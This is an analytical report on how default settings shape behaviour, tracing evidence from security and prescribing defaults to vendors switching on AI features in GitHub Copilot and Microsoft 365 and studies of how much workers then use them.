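| Costs nothing extra | Multi-factor login a year after it became free: 1.8% of users | Security defaults: more than 80% of new tenants kept them |

The percentages measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. But making multi-factor login free had very little effect until Microsoft also turned it on by default, and Swiss firms stayed with a default that cost slightly more than the alternative. In both cases the default seems to have mattered more than the price.

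That may not hold for a product that workers want. Multi-factor login is an extra chore, so few workers would have asked for it even if it were free. A free tool for messages and video calls is more attractive, and each person who starts using it gives colleagues a reason to join.

When Microsoft launched Teams, its workplace messaging tool, it included it by default in Office 365 and Microsoft 365, the suites through which businesses buy Word, Excel and Outlook. A firm that already paid for Office could start using Teams without approving a new supplier or budget. If it preferred Slack, a rival product, it had to pay extra. Slack complained to the European Commission, the EU's competition regulator, which opened an investigation in July 2023. In June 2024 the Commission took the preliminary view that Microsoft had been illegally tying Teams to its dominant office programs since at least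 April 2019. It thought that this gave Teams a distribution advantage, which was increased by limits on how well rival tools worked with Office.

The case ended in September 2025 with a settlement and no finding that Microsoft had broken the law. The terms appear in the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. Microsoft must sell versions of the suites without Teams in Europe at a lower price. After consulting competitors and customers, the Commission obtained a 50% increase in the price difference for some suites. Customers with long-term licences get repeated chances to switch and can take their Teams messages with them. Microsoft must also let competing tools work properly with its office programs. The commitments on price and switching last seven years, and those on compatibility and data last ten. Rivals and customers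 had raised no serious objections to the offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025).

These terms deal with bundling more than with the default. Teams now has a visible price, and a new customer sees suites with and without Teams on Microsoft's website, which comes close to an active choice. But a firm that already has Teams keeps it until it decides to switch. Microsoft had begun selling some suites without Teams during the investigation, but the Commission judged this insufficient. The settlement does not show how much the price, the default and the quality of the product each contributed to Teams' growth.

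### Preset options in hospital records

Hospitals provide a way to test whether expertise makes people less influenced by defaults. The hospital sets the default, and the doctors who can override it have years of training and are responsible for the outcome.

The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals tried two default settings to get doctors to prescribe generic drugs instead of brand-name ones. At first the record system showed internal medicine doctors only the generic versions unless they clicked another tab. That raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points, according to *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016). In November 2014 the hospitals added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. If the doctor left it blank, the patient got the generic drug, even if the doctor had chosen a brand. Generic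 prescribing for ten common conditions rose immediately from 75% to 98%, Penn Medicine reported. Doctors still overrode the default when they saw a reason to, ticking the box 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug whose generic version is known to give different hormone levels.

In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025) later used a comparison group to test a default at the same university. The new default set prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, to a 90-day supply. The share written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Relative to a thyroid drug whose default had stayed the same, the increase was 20.3 percentage points.

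Defaults had much less influence on opioid prescribing. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in the Bronx that randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments either to keep their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field, or to start every new opioid prescription at 10 tablets. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. But it also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, because doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids anyway. After adjustment, the effect of the default was 7.6 percentage points, about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested.

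A trial by Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues in two emergency departments also found that defaults influence prescribing. They randomly varied the preset number of opioid tablets, and 104 professionals wrote 4,320 prescriptions. Each tablet added to the default increased prescriptions by an average of 0.19 tablets, Physician's Weekly reported. MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing* noted that the trial did not record why patients needed the drugs.

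The difference between drugs makes sense if doctors follow a default mainly when they have no strong view. Most have little reason to prefer a brand to its equivalent, but they may well have an opinion about how much pain relief a patient needs. The effect of a default also depends on local habits. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, a new default increased prescribing in line with national guidelines at a site where few doctors had followed them, but had no significant effect at a site where most already did.

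The wider evidence is consistent in direction but not very rigorous. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine changes to defaults in hospitals, and all nine altered what staff ordered. None of the studies was rated as having a low risk of bias. In the most convincing case, a hospital undid the change. Staff ordered a platelet count after 7% of platelet transfusions when they had to select the test, 59.4% when the system preselected it, and 7.5% once the hospital removed the preselection.

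Interviews suggest that professionals can also read a preset number as advice. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* quotes a surgical resident on Epic, the company whose record software the hospital used: "We're very hardwired to believe Epic."

### Why an organisation may be slower to act than a person

An administrator who changes a setting risks more blame than one who leaves it alone. If the change disrupts people's work, they know who made it, whereas problems with an untouched default look like the vendor's fault. When Microsoft tried to persuade organisations to adopt multi-factor login, it found that administrators were short of money and staff and worried about annoying their users. Such worries can be exaggerated. Teams inside Microsoft had predicted that consumers would hate the 2013 requirement, but the company reported that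 the number of hacked accounts fell by more than 80% and more customers stayed.

Often nobody is responsible for the setting. Weinert wrote that many companies have no security experts and often no IT team, so advice to switch on a protection reaches no one who could act on it. Large organisations can have the same problem with a new feature. The security team may assume that the software team has reviewed it, while the software team waits for a request from the department that would use it.

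A vendor can also change a setting that nobody in the organisation has configured, without anyone there acting. In a 2026 notice, Microsoft told administrators that it was changing how its service picks the login method a worker sees first. The change would affect sign-in for customers whose setting was "Microsoft managed", but not for those whose administrators had explicitly enabled or disabled it. Microsoft could also revise its ranking of login methods later. Explicit choices did not always protect customers, however, when Microsoft changed how it pinned Copilot Chat.

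Finally, one administrator's decision can apply to thousands of people. In the hypothetical office of 1,000 workers, 300 would rather not have the AI assistant, and 100 of them turned it off themselves. If only the administrator can change the setting, and never reviews it, all 300 keep the assistant. Turning it off for everyone would take it away from the 700 who like it. Because either choice leaves some workers unhappy, keeping the vendor's default is the easiest decision to defend.

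### What makes organisations choose deliberately

The same concentration of control can also work against inertia, because an hour spent on a setting is easier to justify when it affects 1,000 people than when it affects one. Microsoft expects some customers to spend that time. Its guidance describes security defaults as suitable for organisations that want better security but "don't know how or where to start", and directs those with complex requirements to Conditional Access.

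Security reviews make deliberate choices more likely because they give someone the job of asking what a new feature does with the organisation's data. Reviews take time, though. When Microsoft introduced ready-made Conditional Access policies in 2023, it gave administrators 90 days to adjust or disable them. During that period the software recorded what each policy would have done but did not enforce it, so administrators could see the likely disruption in advance.

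Cost control works best when a feature has its own price. A finance department can question a separately licensed feature at each renewal, but a bundled one has no line of its own on the invoice. A slightly higher share of Swiss businesses than of households were on the cheaper conventional electricity, which is consistent with firms watching costs more closely, although most businesses still stayed with the default.

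In some countries employees have a formal say. German law gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing such a system, so a monitoring feature that the vendor turns on by default must stay off until the council agrees. This depends on someone noticing when an update adds such a feature.

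### Software defaults as a form of regulation

These checks are weakest in organisations with few specialists. A small firm without an IT department is in much the same position as people who owned home wireless routers in the 2000s. Researchers who studied those routers at the time objected to the idea that people could protect themselves online by adjusting their own security and privacy settings, because many had neither the interest nor the skill. For them, the manufacturer's settings worked like a law, and the research found this effect particularly among poor and poorly educated people. Related work urged policymakers to pay attention to how companies set defaults, since those settings affect security, privacy and competition.

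The comparison with law is imperfect because organisations can refuse a default, but the company that sets it can later remove that option. Microsoft (2026) announced that from September 1 it would begin making passkeys the default sign-in method for organisations. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device or in a password manager, and it is harder to steal than a code sent by text message. From February 1, 2027, Microsoft will stop delivering such codes itself, and organisations that still need them will have to pay an outside telecom company. People who use text messages or calls as their second proof of identity will have to register a passkey before they can sign in, and their administrators will not be able to opt out.

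## How do AI features come to be switched on in workplace software?

Vendors seldom ask each existing customer before switching on an AI feature. They usually start by notifying administrators, in a public log of changes or in the console where administrators manage the software. The notice gives a date, and the vendor adds a setting with which administrators can accept or refuse the feature. The setting may have no effect until that date, when the software checks it for every tenant. An administrator's explicit choice of on or off usually stands. If the setting is unconfigured, the vendor's default applies, whether the administrator read the notice and liked the idea or never saw it.

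### New models in GitHub Copilot

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and review code. Its AI assistant is also called Copilot but is separate from the one in Word and Outlook, and it lets programmers choose among models from several companies. Administrators of its business plans used to turn on each new model by hand. In late July 2026, GitHub's notice *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* announced a policy for released models that administrators had not configured. GitHub preset the policy to "enabled" and gave administrators 28 days to change it before it took effect. Enforcement began on August 26 and, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*, reached enterprises at different times up to September 1.

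GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* explains that every new model starts out unconfigured, so an administrator who has approved or refused all the existing models has still made no choice about the next one. To keep new models off until someone has reviewed them, the administrator has to disable the default availability policy itself.

At an invented insurance company, the administrator had turned on two models, turned off one and never touched six others. When GitHub enforced the policy, the six came on and the other three stayed as they were. Then, on September 21, GitHub (2026) announced Grok 4.7, a model from the company xAI, and told administrators that it would come on automatically unless they had turned off the default or disabled that model. The insurer's programmers got it too, because the administrator had left the default on in August, before GitHub offered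 the model.

The insurer's administrator could still reverse this by disabling the policy, which would immediately turn off every model that followed it. GitHub also promised to leave explicit choices alone, which Microsoft had not always done with Copilot Chat.

GitHub kept some models off whatever the policy. These were models still in preview, open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and models that its data retention agreement did not cover, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The default also did not override the restrictions of enterprises that allow only models that keep data in a particular region or that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. The data retention rule still applied in November, when GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 but left it off for business customers until an administrator turned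 it on.

Less than a year earlier, GitHub had treated an unset policy as a refusal. A large customer's enterprise account contains several organisations, and the enterprise administrator can set a policy for all of them or delegate the decision. Because of a bug, organisations could sometimes turn a feature on when the administrator had done neither. In November 2025 GitHub fixed this so that an unconfigured enterprise policy meant "disabled" for the organisations under it, explaining that policies should stay restricted unless the administrator explicitly enabled or delegated them. It left on the features that organisations had already enabled through the bug, to avoid disrupting their work.

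GitHub may still abandon both rules. When it began enforcing the model policy, it said it was considering making the policy an explicit decision, so that each setting would reflect an intentional choice "rather than an inferred one". That would be close to active choice.

### New features in GitHub Copilot

GitHub repeated the procedure for features a month later. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes a changelog entry of September 24 in which GitHub gave administrators 28 days, until October 22, to pick one of three settings. "Enabled" makes current and future eligible features available, "disabled" keeps them off until an administrator approves them, and "let organizations decide" leaves the choice to each organization. GitHub preset the policy to "enabled". It again did not override explicit choices, and features in preview stayed opt-in.

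The feature policy can have larger consequences than the model policy. A new model adds one entry to a programmer's menu, but the feature policy also covers MCP servers, which connect the assistant to tools and data outside the code. Convective, a consultancy that sells help with such settings, advised administrators in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* never to leave MCP servers to a default and to write down who may connect which ones. Enabling the policy does not connect any servers, but it removes a point at which an administrator would have had to approve the connections.

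Before October 22, the policy page displayed a banner with the number of eligible policies an administrator had left unconfigured. Digital Matters could not find a complete list of the affected features in GitHub's announcement or documentation, so the banner was the quickest way to learn how much would change, but only administrators who visited the page saw it.

October 22 was also only the start of a gradual rollout. GitHub's documentation still described the feature policy as inactive that day, according to Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot's defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026). An announced date therefore doesn't reliably show when a feature reached a particular customer, and administrators have to check the account to find out.

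### Microsoft 365 since autumn 2025

Microsoft has used similar procedures for its office software. In a notice to administrators first published in September 2025, Microsoft (2025) described how it automatically installs the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that already have its desktop office programs. It paused the installations in March 2026 and resumed them in June, and they were due to finish by mid-July. Administrators could opt out, and customers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were exempt.

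Microsoft revised that notice three times in June, most recently on June 15, just as the rollout was due to begin. An administrator who stopped following the rollout during the pause had little time to catch up.

Microsoft also added Anthropic's models to Copilot, at first only for organisations whose administrators opted in. In January 2026 it switched them on by default for most business customers, but left them off in the EU, the UK, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

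OpenAI's models followed in July. Microsoft had long run these models on its own cloud, but this change covered models that OpenAI runs itself. It made OpenAI a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. In *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), Microsoft told administrators on July 9 that the setting was off, but that for eligible customers it would turn on automatically 15 days later, on July 24, unless they selected "No users".

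That is a short time to decide who handles an organisation's prompts, and an administrator on summer holiday could have missed it. Microsoft had given administrators 90 days for its ready-made login policies in 2023. Microsoft said its existing data protection commitments would cover the OpenAI-run models, with exceptions listed in its documentation. It also warned that some Copilot features might be unavailable to organisations that refused.

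### What refusing involves

Microsoft has also taken away one of administrators' controls over Copilot Chat. They can still unpin it in Outlook and Teams, but they can no longer remove it from the navigation bar of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The change reached customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland on July 25, 2025, and everyone else on January 28, 2026.

An organisation that wants no Copilot Chat has to change settings in several admin tools. Microsoft's guidance starts with unpinning the assistant, but users can still reach it through a web address. The administrator must then restrict the Copilot app in both the main admin centre and the Teams admin centre, and set another policy for the Edge browser. Blocking the app for everyone would also remove it for workers with a paid Copilot licence, so an organisation where only some workers have one needs a group that contains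 only the licence holders. Microsoft advises against blocking the assistant at the network level, because that can break other parts of its office programs.

None of these steps is difficult for a trained administrator, but together they cost far more effort than leaving the assistant on.

Microsoft sets some defaults by type of customer. Copilot can send search queries to Bing to find current information. If an administrator never configures this, web search is on for ordinary businesses but off for customers in Microsoft's US government cloud and for the Defense Department. In the notice about the Copilot app, Microsoft gave no reason for exempting Europe, though data protection and competition law are likely ones. These exceptions show that Microsoft can sell much the same product with a feature off until someone asks for it.

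### AI in the subscription price

Vendors can also include AI in their existing plans, so that customers no longer decide whether to buy it. In January 2025 Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an add-on to Workspace, its office suite for businesses, and included it in the main plans. The Business Standard plan rose from $12 to $14 per user per month. This saved money for firms that had been paying another $20 per user for Gemini, but firms that had never wanted it also paid the extra $2.

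Microsoft did something similar that month with its subscriptions for individuals and households. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) reports price increases of 43% for the personal plan and 30% for the family plan. These are consumer products, but they led to the clearest legal dispute so far about AI bundling. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was available at the old price, but the regulator said subscribers saw it only after they had begun to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan.

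The Australian complaint was about what Microsoft told its customers, so it does not imply that including AI in a subscription is unlawful. It shows how a price and a default can reinforce each other. Subscribers who did nothing renewed at the higher price with Copilot included, and those who did not know about the cheaper plan could not consider it. The European settlement over Teams had addressed a related problem by making the price of the bundled product visible.

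### Why vendors switch features on

GitHub says it adopted its model policy so that programmers can get the latest models without waiting for an administrator. This is a benefit because models change quickly. GitHub was still listing Claude Fable 5 as an exception in August, and by November it was offering Fable 5.2. It also withdraws older models, so a company that is slow to approve replacements could leave its programmers with few models to choose from. Microsoft said that the OpenAI setting would give customers quicker access to new models, and that installing the Copilot app would make its features easier to find.

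Defaults also save administrators work, which matters most in firms without a full-time administrator. Vendors have used defaults to protect customers too, as Microsoft did with multi-factor login.

The case for speed is strongest when a company has already approved a tool and the vendor adds a better model from a supplier the company already accepts. It is weaker for a new connector, or for a new supplier that will handle confidential prompts, because a review is more likely to find a problem in those cases. GitHub made a similar distinction when it excluded models that its data retention agreement did not cover.

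Vendors also have commercial motives, though these are harder to document. Beignon and colleagues argue that companies have invested so heavily in AI that they need to stimulate demand, and that getting people to use AI features helps justify higher prices. They add that visible AI features make a company look innovative. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from interfaces and published statements, not interviews with the people who chose the defaults.

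Default settings could help a vendor sell AI licences by raising usage figures. Microsoft gives administrators a dashboard showing how many people actively use Copilot Chat and how many prompts they submit. A firm deciding whether to buy or renew paid licences would naturally look at these numbers. Pinning the assistant where everyone can see it probably raises them, even if some of the extra prompts come from curiosity and don't help the firm's work.

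GitHub's billing gives more direct evidence that defaults can affect revenue. Business customers had automatically received a budget of $0 for extra "premium" requests, which blocked further use once they had used up their monthly allowance. In August 2025, GitHub announced that it was replacing this budget with a policy that allowed extra charges by default, so customers that did nothing would no longer be blocked automatically (*Premium request overage policy is generally available for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2025).

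A year later GitHub (2026) announced that its automatic code review would use a "Balanced" level of effort by default. This level gives a deeper analysis than the previous "Lite" level but can use more of the customer's AI budget. The change might well be worth the money, but GitHub was choosing how thoroughly to do a job that it charges for.

Revenue does not fully explain GitHub's choices. GitHub left Claude Fable 5.2 off by default for business customers, although switching it on for all of them would presumably have earned more. It also gave a month's notice of its main changes and let administrators refuse them with one setting. The available evidence does not show how GitHub or Microsoft weighed convenience against income.

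### How interfaces steer people towards AI

Once a feature is available, its designers decide how hard it is to ignore. Beignon and colleagues began systematically collecting examples of such design choices in September 2024 and gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 interfaces in four months. They included only products that predated their generative AI features. They grouped the examples by strategy, then compared them with an established classification of deceptive patterns, which are designs that steer people towards what benefits the company.

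One recurring strategy was to make AI features visually prominent. In Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered its AI assistant in the toolbars on both sides, in the menu bar, in a pop-up tip and when the user selected text.

Some products also exempted AI from their usual interface rules. Snapchat normally moves inactive conversations down the list, but its AI assistant stayed at the top and users could not remove it. In other products, AI interfered with users' existing habits. Pressing the space bar in Notion could open the AI assistant, whereas other commands required a slash, so people could easily open it by accident.

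Beignon and colleagues treat AI that is on by default as a separate pattern. New databases in Notion came with an AI summary field, and users could delete other fields but could only choose "ignore" for this one. Several products let users refuse only temporarily, with buttons such as "maybe later". The Firefox browser, by contrast, now has a single control for blocking its AI features.

The study also examined how interfaces portray AI. Sparkle icons and purple gradients present it as magic, while names such as Copilot and Companion present it as a helpful colleague. Beignon and colleagues argue that both images leave the product's abilities vague, which makes it harder to say that it has failed. The images also shift responsibility to users, who may blame a bad answer on how they worded their request.

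Beignon and colleagues oppose the spread of generative AI on environmental grounds, and they chose examples from software that they and their contacts used. The collection was not meant to be representative, so they give no frequencies. They also did not measure whether the designs increased use, or compare them with the way companies promote other new features. They accept that "deceptive" is an imperfect word, since people generally know they are using AI, and they do not accuse designers of intending harm. The collection is good evidence that these designs exist in widely used products, including office tools such as Slack and Google Docs.

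Vendors run modern office software online, so they can change it overnight for every customer. An organisation that picks a program partly because it has no AI assistant cannot be sure that the program will stay that way, and its original purchasing review will not cover features added later.

### Defaults that changed in 2026

The table compares the main on-or-off changes in the two product families. "Old default" means what happened before the change if an administrator did nothing.

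| Product and setting | Date | Old default | New default | Notice period | Regional exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: Anthropic's models | January 2026 | Off | On | About a month | Off in the EU, EFTA and UK |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows | Resumed mid-June 2026 | Not installed during the pause | Installed automatically | Final revision of the notice on June 15, as the rollout was due to begin | European Economic Area exempt |
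| Microsoft 365 Copilot: models run by OpenAI | July 24, 2026 | Off | On for eligible customers | 15 days | None named in the notice |
| GitHub Copilot: released models | August 26 to September 1, 2026 | Off | On, except open-weight models and those outside the data retention agreement | 28 days | None by region |
| GitHub Copilot: released features | Gradually from October 22, 2026 | Off | On | 28 days | None by region |

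## Does switching AI on lead people to use it?

Few vendors publish what happens after they set or change an AI default. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each released a few figures. In both cases, most people kept the AI settings they started with. Only OpenAI's figures measure use, though, and they come from a case where the software chose for users.

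### The off switch in Firefox

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo faced a backlash when he became Mozilla's chief executive and talked about bringing AI into Firefox. Mozilla then sped up work on AI Controls, which let people turn off some or all of the browser's AI features. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. Users were more likely to turn off features that felt close to generative AI than tools such as translation, which most people found useful.

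Inattention probably explains part of this. In the web search experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider a default. If the same were true of Firefox, the 4% or so who turned something off would be only about 6% of the users who had considered the default and could have objected to it. But far fewer people may think about a browser's AI settings than about their search engine, which they see all day.

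Leaving AI features on is also poor evidence of use. People who never open them have little reason to turn them off, and Mozilla's figures do not distinguish these people from daily users. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Some of the strongest objectors may also have changed browsers, which would leave them out of the figures.

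### The model router in ChatGPT

A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, which makes it better at hard questions but slower and more expensive to run. ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model used to pick it from a menu. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a router with its GPT-5 models that selects a fast model or a reasoning model based on each question.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures on August 10, observed that, by these figures, few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o, an earlier model.

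OpenAI had no control group, and it released the router alongside new models that people would have wanted to try anyway, so curiosity may explain some of the increase. But curiosity alone probably didn't multiply reasoning use among free users by seven, since so few of them had been choosing it before.

A worker still has to click an icon in Word, but the router ran the reasoning model for people automatically, and many of them presumably never knew. This kind of default can lead people to use AI without deciding to.

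In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a $5 plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro. GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, became the default, and people could still select "Thinking" by hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED source who said that slow answers had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, one of OpenAI's main measures of success. Reasoning models also cost more to run. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggests that the company was counting on many people not checking which model they had.

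If the source is right, the default increased use of one feature but drove some people away from the product. The coverage doesn't include a figure for reasoning use after the change, but a fall back towards 1% among free users would be good evidence that the router had caused the rise.

The router also sent conversations that showed signs of mental distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI had considered better at handling them. Free users lost this protection along with the router, although OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Instant now scores better on safety tests.

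Microsoft has since added a similar feature to Copilot, called "auto mode", which picks a model for each task. In October 2026 the company reported that 90% of Copilot queries used this mode (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). The figure does not show how many people chose the mode and how many never picked a model.

### Copilot licences and Copilot users

Most of the evidence about offices also concerns Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version, requires a licence, which Microsoft calls a seat, for each person, unlike Copilot Chat.

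Sales of the paid version of Copilot have grown quickly from a low base. Microsoft claimed 15 million paid seats in January, when it had 450 million business subscribers, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. By late July the number had reached 30 million, up from 20 million at the previous count (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, put all paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October. On those figures, roughly 6% of paid Microsoft 365 seats include the paid Copilot.

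A seat is access that an organisation has bought for someone, so the number of seats measures availability. Foley notes that the count leaves out people who use Copilot Chat, the default version. In November 2026 Microsoft began to limit certain Copilot Chat features for people without a paid licence, so at least some of them may use it heavily. Administrators can neither see nor adjust the limits (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*).

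Microsoft's statements about activity are harder to interpret. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that Copilot's average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams" and that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. In October it said daily users had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but gave no new user numbers. An average per user can be high even if many licence holders never open the product, and a growth rate without a starting figure doesn't show how many people use it.

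Outside estimates are much less favourable. The research company Sensor Tower counted about six million daily users of the Copilot app in February 2026, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT, according to UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*. This count may miss people who only use Copilot inside Word or Teams, and paid seats have doubled since January. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reported in July that far fewer people returned to Copilot each week than had licences.

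### What British civil servants did with it

Trials inside the British government better show how often people use a licence once they have one. The largest gave the paid version of Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 government employees for the last three months of 2024, according to Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The adoption rate stayed at 80% throughout, and participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*.

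In the same months, the Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot with 1,000 licences. About 66% of participants used Copilot at least once a week and 30% at least once a day, according to PC Perspective's *The M365 Copilot Assitants, Zey Do Nothing* (2025). Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per person per working day over 63 working days, which comes to about 72 actions each. Even so, 72% of participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied.

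These results are compatible, because a person can count as an active user after very few actions. Someone who asks for one meeting summary a week raises the adoption rate as much as someone who drafts every email with Copilot. An institution that wants to know whether AI has changed its work would learn more from the number of tasks done with AI than from the number of users.

About 70% of the department's participants were volunteers, and the department selected the other 30% at random. A default also reaches people who would never have volunteered, and they might well use AI less.

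### Randomised trials of access

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm recruited workers who relied heavily on Microsoft's office programs, and about half received the paid Copilot, though they did not have to use it. Because chance decided who got Copilot, the trial can show the effect of having access. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, tracked use for six months through the software's own records.

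About 90% of the workers with access tried Copilot at least once, but only 1.6% used it every week. The median worker used it in 39% of the weeks. The share of workers using it each week peaked at 55% when they first received it, which the researchers attributed to curiosity and to introductory training at some firms. The share held at about 37% in the last two months.

Giving people access to Copilot had a much smaller effect than regular use did, because many people rarely used it. Access reduced time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they were given access. Time in meetings did not change significantly for either group, even though people used Copilot most during video meetings.

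Copilot was new and less capable then, which may have reduced use. But the firms had volunteered for the study and may have picked keen employees. The records also missed other AI tools, so a worker who used only ChatGPT would appear to use no AI.

An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba came closer to the defaults in office software, because the AI's suggestions appeared without anyone asking for them. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job, who handled complaints about refunds, exchanges and deliveries by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an extra message box in which an AI assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The agent could send the text with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

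Agents used the assistant's suggestions in 21.5% of chats. Of the agents, 17.9% never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat. Use rose over the four weeks, mainly because agents sent more suggestions without editing them. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings used the assistant more, and agents used it less when handling more chats at once.

Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 8.2% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Service got worse among the agents who had the best ratings beforehand. These agents used the assistant less than others did, so over-reliance is an unlikely explanation. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several customers at once.

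Agents could use the assistant with one click, but they still wrote their own reply in nearly four out of five chats. The suggestion had no effect if the agent did nothing, unlike a recommendation that is already filled in.

Both trials compared people who had the tool with people who did not. Neither included a group that could turn the tool on themselves, so the results show how much people use AI they are given, but not how much of that use comes from the default.

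### When nobody asked for the help

Use may be low partly because people dislike unrequested help. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two online experiments that tested this with full-time American workers. Participants read a short scenario in which they were preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions they asked for help, and in others the helper offered it unasked. Participants then rated how much the helper made them question their own competence ("self-threat") and how willing they would be to accept the help.

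The first experiment, with 761 people, compared ChatGPT with a human colleague named Taylor. Higher scores mean more threat or more willingness.

| Helper | Who started | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Participant asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Colleague offered | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Participant asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT offered | 2.70 | 4.91 |

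Participants felt more threatened by help they hadn't asked for, whether it came from ChatGPT or Taylor, though the increase was smaller for ChatGPT. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and less likely to expect to use the helper again. Even when participants had asked for help, they found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor.

In the second experiment, 571 people read about an invented AI add-on for PowerPoint. It either waited for a request, offered help and asked whether to proceed, or produced a draft presentation without asking. Self-threat was 2.47 when the participant asked for help, 2.93 after an offer and 2.84 after an uninvited draft. The difference between the offer and the draft was not statistically significant, so asking permission first didn't seem to make the help more welcome.

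In some scenarios, participants imagined asking for help, and people who ask for help have presumably already decided that it would be useful. That could explain some of the difference in willingness. The experiments also measured what people thought they would do rather than what they did, and the effect of unrequested AI help on self-threat in the first experiment was small. At Alibaba, where agents saw unrequested suggestions all day, use went up. Those agents were new to the job and handled routine complaints, so advice may have hurt their pride less than it would have hurt a consultant's.

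It is therefore safer for a software company to leave an AI assistant in a toolbar by default than to promote it with a pop-up. An unopened assistant in a toolbar annoys few people, and Firefox's figures suggest that few will bother to remove it. A pop-up is more likely to get a first click, but it may make some workers less willing to use the tool again.

### Pushes stronger than a default

Many workers started using AI without a default setting. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard in which 41% of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. In another survey they cite, 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. ChatGPT was a separate website at that time, so most of these people had to seek it out. They evidently wanted to use it, so a default would add little for them.

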